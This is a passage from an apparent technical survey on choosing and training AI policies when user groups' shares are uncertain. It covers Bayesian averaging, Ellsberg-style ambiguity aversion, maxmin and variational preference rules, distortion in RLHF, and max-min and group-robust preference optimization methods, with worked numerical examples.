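Savage's conditions alone do not imply the averaging rule. A designer who treats each possible share as a state of the world and V_w as the outcome can also satisfy them by maximizing the expected value of a concave function of V_w. To rule this out, a Bayesian must also assume reduction, the principle that only the overall probability of each final outcome matters, however many stages produce it. In the worked example, a randomly chosen user belongs to A with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A designer who accepts reduction treats this 0.6 exactly like a share of 0.6 from a census. If the rewards are also the designer's utilities for what happens to a single user, maximizing expected utility means maximizing expected V_w.

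Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, separates the two stages more generally. The first is uncertainty within a model, such as which ball will come out of an urn with a given composition. The second is uncertainty about which model is right, such as what the urn contains. Applying expected utility at both stages turns uncertainty about models into ordinary risk and, as Marinacci points out, ignores the distinction between them.

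Reduction is easier to accept for a single user than for a whole population. If the designer knows that A's share is 0.6, Bold will be useless to 40% of users. If the share is either 0.4 or 0.8, Bold will be useless to either 60% or 20% of them. Serving more people doesn't average out this uncertainty, since a mistake about the share affects the whole population at once. A designer who accepts reduction has to be indifferent between the known share and the uncertain one.

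Many people don't choose as the theory requires. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* lists several experiments in which people violated the sure-thing principle, and Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of bets on an urn with unknown contents is a famous challenge to it. This evidence makes it harder to claim that the conditions are self-evident, though it doesn't refute a principle about how people should choose.

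### Where the belief comes from

A designer who accepts the whole argument still has to pick the probabilities, because the conditions do not determine them. Gilboa and Marinacci think this undermines the approach. They argue that other people should share a belief if there are good reasons for it, and that if there are none, it is strange to base an important decision on it. They consider it more rational to admit ignorance.

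Trying to be neutral by spreading the probability evenly over the possible weights does not avoid the problem, because the winner can depend on whether we spread it over shares or selection ratios. If every share of A between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely, the mean share is 0.6 and Bold wins. The same range corresponds to selection ratios between 0.58 and 3.5. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the mean share is about 0.55 and Compromise wins.

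Small differences in the designer's belief can also change the choice. Suppose A's share is either 0.4 or 0.8. Bold wins if the probability that the share is 0.8 is above 3/7, or about 43%. A designer who puts that probability at 50% chooses Bold, while a colleague with the same evidence who puts it at 40% chooses Compromise. Such disagreements occur even when data are plentiful. Gilboa and Marinacci describe an imaginary 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites and finds estimates from 25% to 53%.

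Bayesians can reply that the choice of policy makes little difference to the expected value near the threshold. The designer at 50% expects to lose 0.2 by choosing Compromise, and the one at 40% expects to lose 0.08 by choosing Bold. But the actual loss can be much larger. If A's share turns out to be 0.4, Bold is worth 1.2 less than Compromise.

The switch is also sudden partly because the designer has to pick one finished policy outright. Suppose the designer instead trains a policy that can give either a response like Bold or a response like Compromise. Suppose also that the reference policy gives each half of the time, and that τ, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. The policy trained by the designer at 50% then gives the Bold response 55% of the time, and the policy trained by the one at 40% gives it 48% of the time. The difference is larger when τ is smaller.

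Another reply is that evidence will eventually lead the designers to agree, provided that neither has ruled out the truth in advance. This depends on the kind of evidence. If one designer's belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 3 and 2, and another's has parameters 2 and 3, their means are 0.6 and 0.4. After both see a random sample of 100 users, their means differ by less than 0.01. But another 100,000 raters who chose to join would not settle a disagreement about the selection ratio.

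The most useful reply in practice is sensitivity analysis, in which the designer varies the belief and checks whether the choice changes. This is simple for the averaging rule because only the mean matters. Two people who disagree about the shape of the distribution can ignore their disagreement if both of their means are above 4/7. In the worked example, Compromise ranks above Cautious under every belief on the range from 0.4 to 0.8, so the designer can discard Cautious without settling on a belief. The choice between Bold and Compromise does depend on the belief. Sensitivity analysis can't settle that choice, so a strict Bayesian still has to pick a mean.

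Other rules also require judgment. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the plausible shares run from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.9. Gilboa and Marinacci concede a similar point about classical statistics, where the researcher chooses the tests and significance levels.

The strength of the objection also depends on the size of the problem. Savage meant the theory for what he called small worlds. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* explains that people in such worlds can consider everything relevant in advance. Gilboa and Marinacci likewise find a prior easier to justify when the unknown is a fixed, limited set of parameters, because similar past cases may suggest a prior. Population shares are closer to this than wars or financial crises are. A company that has launched several products could check how its early users differed from its raters each time. But if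 the list of groups is incomplete, averaging over their shares will not reveal the missing group.

### Whether standard training computes the average

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons might expect to get the average reward under the pool's weights. As Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, the resulting reward model instead ranks responses by their Borda counts. The reason is visible in the loss function. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that for every response y

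Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y preferred to y′)

with both sums running over the other responses y′. The model's predicted wins for y must add up to its actual wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The right-hand side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor.

The worked example shows the difference this makes if we treat its three policies as three responses to one prompt, give everyone in a group that group's reward, and set A's share at 0.4.

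| Response | Average reward | Borda count if raters always pick their favorite | Borda count if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Compromise | 5.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If raters always pick the response they like better, training ranks Cautious first, although Compromise has a clearly higher average. B's members prefer Cautious to Compromise by only half a point, but each of their votes counts as much as a vote from A, whose members prefer Compromise by 2.5 points. If raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, B's members pick Cautious over Compromise only 62% of the time. This inconsistency reflects how weak their preference is, so Compromise comes first.

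Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a condition under which the two rankings agree. Pooled training orders responses by average reward if individual rewards' deviations from each response's average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution. This is plausible for random noise but not for groups with opposing tastes. The example fails the condition because the groups differ by ten points on Bold and not at all on Cautious.

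Where the rankings differ, Borda counts generally give less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this hurts the low-income students in their Pell Grant example, but that a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

### How much average reward training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity they call distortion. It is the highest average reward any policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that training may achieve only half of the highest possible average reward.

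In their setup every person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's reward. The number β describes how consistently people choose. Someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

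(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

when there are many responses, even with unlimited data. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

The proof uses a population in which every response wins half of its comparisons. For β = 5, suppose 1% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 99% value the special response at 0 and every other response at about 0.004. The 1% have strong enough preferences to exactly offset the other 99%. The special response has an average reward about 2.5 times as high as the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons. Almost everyone in this population is nearly indifferent, so the bound describes an extreme case rather than a typical loss.

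Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons, and the guarantee holds even if the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Ordinary RLHF does worse. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the optimal factor. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives an upper bound of twice the optimal factor, which is tighter only when the optimal factor is above 2. For β = 1, the older bound is tighter and limits the distortion to 1.17.

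Gölz and colleagues found that, with a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which the reference policy almost never gives. Take β = 10, and suppose most people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the few people who prefer b. If raters compare a and b directly rarely enough, the reward model ranks b above a. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving c, so it gives b almost all the time, although a's average reward is about 500 times as high.

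In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original study, traced this failure to the choice of comparisons. Their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyzes RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer limits how high or low the scores can go. They show that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. A thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a B of only about 7. If the responses in the data come from the reference policy, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

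This makes the exponential result much less worrying for a developer who collects comparisons on the model's current answers. It doesn't make pooled training equivalent to averaging, because a loss that grows with β remains. It also doesn't address the mismatch between raters and users, because distortion is measured against the raters' average.

A designer who wants the highest expected V_w therefore has to replace the pool's weights with the mean weights, w̄, and add up rewards instead of votes. With group labels, the designer can fit a separate reward model to each group, put the models on a common scale and combine them using w̄. Disagreement inside a group can still distort that group's reward. Brodkey and colleagues studied a method that can give different groups different answers, and proved that its distortion within a group approaches 1 if nearly all of the group's members share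 a favorite response that the policy is free to give.

More information from each rater would also help. If the same person judges the same pair many times, the split in their answers shows how strong the preference is. Existing datasets rarely include such repeated judgments. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long raters take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The method uses a psychological model of choice and response time to estimate the average reward difference, and assumes that all raters require the same amount of evidence before they decide.

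## Ambiguity aversion and the worst-case rule

The averaging rule treats an uncertain share like a known share with the same mean. Many people treat known and unknown proportions differently, even in bets much simpler than choosing a policy. Economists developed their version of the worst-case rule partly to explain such choices.

### Bets on unknown urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns that each hold 100 balls, and each ball is either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each color. The unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet on a color pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has that color, and nothing otherwise.

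Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which color they bet on, but for either color they preferred to bet on the known urn. No single probability fits both preferences. If p is the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, preferring the known urn for red requires p to be below 0.5. Preferring it for black requires 1 − p to be below 0.5, so p must also be above 0.5. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

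The other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Payoff if red (30 balls) | Payoff if black | Payoff if yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer to bet on "red" rather than "black", but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". With probabilities r, b and y for the three colors, the first preference implies r > b, but the second implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow pays $100 whichever bet you choose, so these people violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

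People who make the common choices may be comparing the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. The worst payoff alone can't explain their choices, since all four bets can pay nothing. Black's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while red's is exactly 1/3. "Red or yellow" might win only 1/3 of the time, while "black or yellow" wins exactly 2/3 of the time. Ranking the bets by their lowest expected payoff matches the common choices, with $33 for red against $0 for black, and $67 for "black or yellow" against $33 for "red or yellow".

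Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of information that depends on its amount, its reliability, and how well different sources agree. Ambiguity can be high even when data are plentiful, if people doubt that the data are relevant, as with a thousand raters who chose to join a pool. Ellsberg also reported that several people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing that they conflicted with Savage's axioms.

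### How common these choices are

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, reviewed 40 experiments with urns like these. The share of participants who were ambiguity averse ranged from 8% to 93% and averaged about 57%. In studies that tested for a strict preference, for instance by offering a larger prize for the ambiguous bet, the average was 51%. Without such a test, a Bayesian who is indifferent between two bets might look ambiguity averse just by choosing the one with known odds.

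Participants may also suspect that the experimenter has stacked the urn against them. To rule this out, Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer nails into a board and then bounced rubber balls off the nails to determine the urn's contents, so that nobody could know the odds in advance. About 40% of the students avoided the ambiguous color, and about 25% sought it out.

Each student made only one choice, because someone who makes several can partly hedge, for example by betting on a color in one question and against it in the next. *Randomize at your Own Risk* tested the usual practice of paying for one randomly selected choice, and its results suggest that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treat all their choices as a single problem. These participants can appear neutral toward ambiguity, so some experiments may understate how common ambiguity aversion is.

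Outside the laboratory, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, asked 2,177 Dutch adults to choose between lotteries with known odds and bets on the stock market. They classified 27% as ambiguity averse, 23% as ambiguity seeking and 30% as nearly neutral. The choices of the other 20% were too erratic to show a clear attitude. On average, people disliked ambiguity about likely events but liked it about unlikely ones, which a pure worst-case rule does not predict.

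People who avoid ambiguity may not be thinking about the worst case. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) offered 708 Americans a bet that wins if two balls drawn with replacement from an unknown urn have the same color. If the share of red balls is p, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5 even in the worst case. Yet 55% of participants valued this bet less than a plain 50-50 bet for the same $3 prize. On average, they valued the plain bet at $1.18 and the two-ball bet at $1.01. Participants who valued the two-ball bet less also tended to dislike complicated bets with known odds, so they may have been avoiding complexity as much as ambiguity.

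### Maxmin expected utility

A designer who wants to use the worst-case rule therefore needs a better reason than the fact that people choose this way. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler offered one by deriving the rule from conditions on preferences, much as Savage had done for expected utility.

Their theory starts with a set of states, exactly one of which is true. An act f assigns to each state s a lottery f(s) with known odds, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of that lottery. A prior P gives each state a probability. The decision maker has a set C of priors and ranks f at least as high as g exactly when

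min Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ min Σ P(s) u(g(s))

where the sums run over the states and each minimum is over the priors P in C. The set C is closed, so it includes its boundary, and convex, so it includes every average of its members.

| In the theory | In the choice of a policy |
|---|---|
| State s | The group of a randomly chosen user |
| Prior P | A weight vector w |
| Act f | A policy π |
| Utility u(f(s)) | The group reward R_g(π) |
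| Set of priors C | The set of plausible weights W |

With these substitutions, the expected utility of an act is V_w, and the formula becomes the worst-case rule over plausible weights. In the theory, a lottery has the same utility in every state, but here the same answer may please group A and annoy group B. The outcomes therefore have to be how well an answer suits the user, rather than the answers. This again requires a common reward scale for the two groups.

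### What the axioms ask of a designer

Four of the six axioms also appear in the Bayesian theory. The first requires complete and transitive rankings, so the axioms rule out a designer who would rather leave Bold and Compromise unranked.

Monotonicity requires the designer to rank a policy at least as high as another if it serves every group at least as well. For example, a policy that gives A 7 and B 5 can't rank below Compromise, which gives them 7 and 4. (Participants who turned down the two-ball bet appear to violate this axiom.)

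Continuity rules out policies that are infinitely better or worse than others. If the designer ranks Compromise above Cautious and Cautious above Bold, then a policy that nearly always answers like Compromise and otherwise like Bold must rank above Cautious. Non-degeneracy means that the designer prefers at least one policy to another.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the Bayesian premise of independence, under which mixing two policies with the same third policy, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. Their replacement, certainty independence, requires this only when the third policy has the same reward for every group, as Cautious does. For shares between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest value is 5.2 for Compromise and 4 for Bold. If each answers like Cautious half of the time, these become 4.85 and 4.25, and Compromise still ranks higher.

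Mixing each of two policies with a third that favors one group can reverse their ranking. The third might be a policy named Niche that gives group A 2.5 and group B 10. The designer in the worked example can't mix policies, but the axioms also cover hypothetical options.

| Policy | Reward for A | Reward for B | V_w if A's share is 0.4 | V_w if A's share is 0.8 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
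| Niche | 2.5 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Half Bold, half Niche | 6.25 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Half Compromise, half Niche | 4.75 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Compromise beats Bold, but an equal mix of Bold and Niche beats an equal mix of Compromise and Niche. Bold does badly when A is small and Niche does badly when A is large, so mixing them is a hedge. A designer who follows full independence cannot take this hedge into account.

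The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the designer ranks two policies equally, any mixture of them ranks at least as high. For instance, Bold and Niche both have a lowest value of 4, and their half-and-half mixture has a lowest value of 5.5. A Bayesian who ranks two policies equally must give every mixture of them that same rank.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms other than non-degeneracy exactly when the formula above represents them for some utility function and some set C. If the preferences also satisfy non-degeneracy, C is unique.

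With two groups, plotting each policy as a point with coordinates R_A and R_B shows why a minimum appears. The policies that the designer ranks at least as high as a sure reward of c for everybody form a region of this plot. Uncertainty aversion makes the region convex, and certainty independence makes it a cone with its tip at (c, c). A closed convex cone is the intersection of half-planes bounded by lines through its tip. By monotonicity, each of these lines has the form a × R_A + (1 − a) × R_B = c for some share a between 0 and 1. Certainty independence also ensures that the same shares appear for every c. A policy is therefore worth at least c exactly when its weighted average is at least c at every such share, which means that its lowest weighted average is at least c.

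The theorem does not determine where the set C comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it to be either a less precise version of a Bayesian's subjective prior or the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, as in Abraham Wald's earlier work. Nehring (2016) doubts that a formula fitted to choices can reveal anything beyond the choices. A designer who acts as if A's share lies between 0.4 and 0.8 may believe that the range is wider but be less cautious about it.

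### The choice of set

To apply the rule, the designer only needs to check the extreme points of W, which are the weight vectors that are not averages of other vectors in W. Every other vector in W is an average of extreme points. Because V_w is linear in w, its value at such a vector is the same average of its values at the extreme points, so it can't be lower than all of them. For a range of shares, the extreme points are the two ends. A designer who thinks A's share is either 0.4 or 0.8 will therefore always make the same choice as one who thinks it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

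If A's share lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest values are 5.2 for Compromise, 4.5 for Cautious and 4 for Bold, so the rule selects Compromise. If every share from 0 to 1 is plausible, the lowest value is still 4.5 for Cautious but falls to 4 for Compromise and 0 for Bold, so the rule selects Cautious.

| Plausible shares of A | Lowest value of Bold | Lowest value of Compromise | Lowest value of Cautious | Choice |
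|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.5 | Bold |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | Compromise |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | Cautious |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | Cautious |

The worst-case rule requires someone to specify which cases to consider, and the choice of this set matters as much as the choice of rule. With a narrow set, the worst-case rule selects Bold, as the averaging rule does at a mean share of 0.6, but with a wider set it can select either of the other policies.

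Only the lower limit matters in this example, because none of the three policies serves B better than A. The rule selects Bold if the limit is above 4/7, Compromise if it is between 1/6 and 4/7, and Cautious if it is below 1/6. The averaging rule has the same thresholds for the mean share, so a worst-case designer here acts like a Bayesian who is certain that A's share is at the lower limit. This equivalence no longer holds when policies favor different groups. The worst share for Niche is 0.8, and no single share gives both Niche and Bold their lowest values.

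### Why 0.4 and not 0.39?

A critic can object that a share of 0.4 counts fully while a share of 0.39 doesn't count at all, although no evidence about raters could justify such a sharp cutoff.

Defenders can answer that the exact position of the line rarely matters. Moving the lower limit from 0.4 to 0.39 reduces the lowest value of Bold by 0.1 and that of Compromise by 0.03, and leaves Cautious unchanged. Compromise remains the choice. The designer only has to defend the claim that the limit is between 1/6 and 4/7, not the exact value of 0.4. A Bayesian can defend a mean share in the same way.

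The two readings of the set also suggest different ways to choose the limit. On the statistical reading, it should come from evidence. In the pool with 700 raters from A and 300 from B, a limit of 0.4 means that A's members were at most 3.5 times as likely to join as B's, and a limit of 0.39 raises that to 3.65. A company can investigate this ratio, but it is unlikely to find a reason to stop at exactly 3.5. Ellsberg's three-color urn is unusual because the known number of red balls sets a hard limit on the others.

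On the subjective reading, the limit describes how cautious the designer is. We can measure it by asking the designer what guaranteed reward for everyone would be as good as Bold. An answer of 4 implies a lower limit of 0.4, and an answer of 3.9 implies 0.39. This explains what the number means but gives designers little help in deciding how cautious to be.

These answers are convincing when the limit is far from a threshold, as it is here, but weaker near one. Reducing the lower limit from 0.17 to 0.16 takes Compromise's lowest value from 4.51 to 4.48, which is enough to make the rule switch from Compromise to Cautious. If A's share then turns out to be 0.7, the average user gets 1.6 points less from Cautious than they would have from Compromise. A designer might also consider 0.16 extremely unlikely, but the rule ignores how likely a share is once it is in the set.

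### Mixing the worst case with the best

Alpha-maxmin, which goes back to work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, also considers the best case. The designer picks a number α between 0 and 1 and chooses the policy that does best on a weighted average of its lowest and highest values:

maximize over π: α × min V_w(π) + (1 − α) × max V_w(π)

with w in W for both. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 0 gives a rule that looks only at the best case. For shares from 0.4 to 0.8, Bold scores 8 − 4α, Compromise scores 6.4 − 1.2α and Cautious scores 4.5. Bold therefore wins if α is below 4/7, and Compromise wins if it is above. If every share is plausible, Bold wins for α below 3/7, Compromise wins between 3/7 and 5/6, and Cautious wins above 5/6.

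A designer's choices may not reveal how much ambiguity there is, described by W, separately from how much the designer dislikes it, described by α, even though the formula is appealing because it seems to separate them. With two groups, a designer who uses a range from 0.4 to 0.8 for A's share and an α of 3/4 ranks all policies exactly as a pure worst-case designer with a range from 0.5 to 0.7 does. For a policy that favors A, for example, both use a share of 0.5 for A, since 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.5.

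The rule has also been difficult to derive from axioms. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed axioms in 2004, but *The alpha-MEU Model*, a comment on their work, showed that with finitely many states, these axioms hold only if α is 0 or 1. This result applies to a model with a finite list of user groups. Hartmann (2021) later found axioms that work for every α except 1/2, and traced the problem of multiple representations to conditions on preferences.

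### Charging a penalty for implausible weights

Variational preferences deal more directly with the sharp line at the edge of the set. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, let the minimum run over all priors but add a penalty for the implausible ones. For policies, the rule is

maximize over π: min [V_w(π) + c(w)]

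where the minimum is over all weight vectors. The penalty c(w) is a convex function that is never negative and is zero for at least one vector. Because the penalty raises the total, an implausible vector determines the minimum only if the policy does very badly there. The worst-case rule is the special case in which c is zero inside W and infinite outside it. Another special case, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a best estimate, gives the multiplier preferences that Hansen and Sargent introduced in economics.

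Suppose the designer's best estimate of A's share a is 0.6, and the penalty is

c(a) = 25 × (a − 0.6)²

A share of 0.4 then has a penalty of 1 point and a share of 0.39 has a penalty of 1.10, so there is no longer a sharp cutoff between them. Bold's lowest total is 4 + 1 = 5, at a share of 0.4. Compromise's lowest total is 5.71, at a share of 0.54. Cautious scores 4.5. The designer chooses Compromise because 5.71 is the highest of the three.

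The designer still has to decide how steep the penalty should be. Compromise wins if the 25 is replaced with any number between about 1.4 and 114. Below that range, the penalty on far-fetched shares is so small that Cautious wins. Above it, the designer hardly considers any share except 0.6, and Bold wins. The range is wide, but the designer must also choose the shape of the penalty, whereas specifying a plain range of shares takes only two numbers.

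Variational preferences also violate certainty independence, because the penalty stays the same size when the differences between policies shrink. With the penalty above, Compromise beats Bold. But if each policy answers like Cautious 90% of the time and keeps its own behavior for the other 10%, the mixture with Bold scores 4.64 and the mixture with Compromise scores 4.63, so the ranking reverses. A designer with these preferences is less cautious when less is at stake. This could be sensible for a small product feature, but it means the choice between two policies can depend on how much of the model's behavior they affect.

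## Training a model for the worst-off rater group

A designer with three finished policies can apply the worst-case rule by comparing each policy's lowest value. During training, a developer has to search through every policy the model could learn, and the worst-off group can change along the way. Training methods therefore alternate between finding the groups that the current model serves worst and adjusting the model in their favor. Two methods from 2024 that follow the worst-case rule over groups established this pattern.

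### Finding hidden groups and raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began by proving that a single reward model fails some groups. They measure the difference between two groups' tastes by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the first of two responses, the distance is 0.7. With two groups, pooled training costs a group at least

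C × d × (1 − s)

compared with a policy tailored to that group. Here d is the distance, s is the group's share of the comparisons, and C depends on the model and the strength of the KL penalty. A group that supplied 20% of the data therefore has a lower bound four times as high as a group that supplied 80%.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies to any shared policy, since none can match a tailored policy for every group when the groups disagree. In the worked example, group B gets 4.5 points less from Bold than from Cautious, and group A gets 5.5 points less from Cautious than from Bold. Max-min training changes how the groups share this loss but can't remove it.

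The method requires a reward model for each group. If the records show who made each comparison but not which group that person belongs to, the developer can look for groups with an expectation-maximization algorithm. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model per group, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
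2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons made by the raters assigned to it.

Suppose a rater made three choices. The first group's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the second group's model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.43 and 0.11, so the algorithm assigns the rater to the first group. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, the algorithm had placed every rater correctly after four rounds.

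The developer then looks for the policy that solves

maximize over π: min R_g(π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the minimum over the groups. At each training step, the algorithm picks the group with the lowest current reward and updates the policy using only that group's reward model. This again requires a common reward scale, which separately fitted reward models don't guarantee.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small older model, using film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training made the reviews positive but long, while max-min training made them positive and short. The test was easy because a single review can satisfy both groups.

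For a larger test, they trained Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, for three pairs of groups with different tastes, with GPT-4 playing the raters. The baselines were single reward models trained on pools in which the first group outnumbered the second by up to ten to one. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. These are the results for one pair:

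| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 55.9% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 55.6% | 48.9% | 52.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 58.1% | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 56.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

In all three pairs, max-min training had the best result for the worse-off group and the best average. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Many of the differences could be noise, although the second group did worse under 10:1 pooling than under 1:1 pooling in every pair.

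The higher average is surprising because a policy that maximizes the average can't have a lower average than one that maximizes the minimum. Unless the difference is noise, the pooled baseline must not have maximized the average, possibly because pooling counts votes instead of adding up rewards. A fairer comparison would use the same separate reward models for both rules, averaging their scores in one case and taking the minimum in the other.

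Max-min training also can't make up for a shortage of data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that it performs poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. Separate reward models can't learn from what the groups have in common, so the paper trained reward models that share some features across groups. This raised win rates by up to 20% over max-min training.

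### Giving more weight to groups with high loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They start from direct preference optimization, where the loss for group g, written L_g, is the average over that group's comparisons of

−log σ(τ × [log(π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the answer that the rater chose and y₋ is the one they rejected. The loss is low if training has made the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Group robust preference optimization minimizes the highest group loss, which is the same as

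minimize over π: max Σ w_g L_g(π)

with the maximum over all weight vectors w. The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. For the weights, it multiplies each w_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the weights start at the pool's 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, η is 1, and the losses are 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. The first update gives

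A: 0.7 × exp(0.4) = 1.044

B: 0.3 × exp(0.9) = 0.738

Dividing both by their sum, 1.782, gives weights of 0.586 and 0.414. The developer adjusts the model using these weights. Say this raises A's loss to 0.45 and lowers B's to 0.75. The second update gives

A: 0.586 × exp(0.45) = 0.919

B: 0.414 × exp(0.75) = 0.876

and the weights become 0.512 and 0.488. B keeps gaining weight for as long as its loss is higher than A's. If the losses become equal, the weights stop changing.

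The algorithm draws one comparison at a time and divides its loss by the rater group's share of the data, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, averaging the models from all the steps gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The proof covers the case where developers train only a language model's last layer.

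The weights this process produces do not estimate population shares. They can also be a poor guide to which groups are badly served, because a group's loss is high if its choices are hard to predict. If B's members split evenly on every pair, no policy can bring B's loss below log 2, or about 0.69, while the loss for a group whose members agree 95% of the time can be as low as 0.20. The algorithm would keep adding weight to B even though no policy could reduce B's loss any further.

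Also unlike the designer's problem, this method includes the group's name in each prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues showed that if the policy can take any form, the worst-case version of the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, has the same solution as the ordinary version. In the worked example, a model that knew each user's group could give A the answers of Bold and B those of Cautious, whatever the groups' shares. The weights still matter for a real model with limited capacity and training, but they no longer determine which group's tastes the model follows when the groups disagree.

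Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, with respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained the small model Gemma-2B to prefer each country's most popular answer over a random alternative. The baseline was identity preference optimization, which is similar to direct preference optimization but uses a squared loss. The robust version used the same loss. Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and the gap between countries narrowed. They did not report an average across countries.

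They also ran simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. The robust method again had the lowest worst-group loss, but it was only slightly better than reweighting by group size when size was the main difference between the groups.

### Keeping the weights within a plausible set

A developer can turn this method into the worst-case rule over plausible weights by moving the weights back to the edge of the set W whenever an update takes them outside it. If A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8, B's weight can't exceed 0.6. In the calculation above, B's weight had reached 0.488. If B's loss stayed 0.2 above A's, three more updates would raise B's weight to 0.635, and the developer would reset it to 0.6. Among the three finished policies, the unrestricted method corresponds to choosing Cautious and the restricted one to choosing Compromise.

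Ramesh and colleagues worried that their objective might be too conservative, so they proposed a version that mixes average and worst-case loss:

(1 − χ) Σ m_g L_g + χ max L_g

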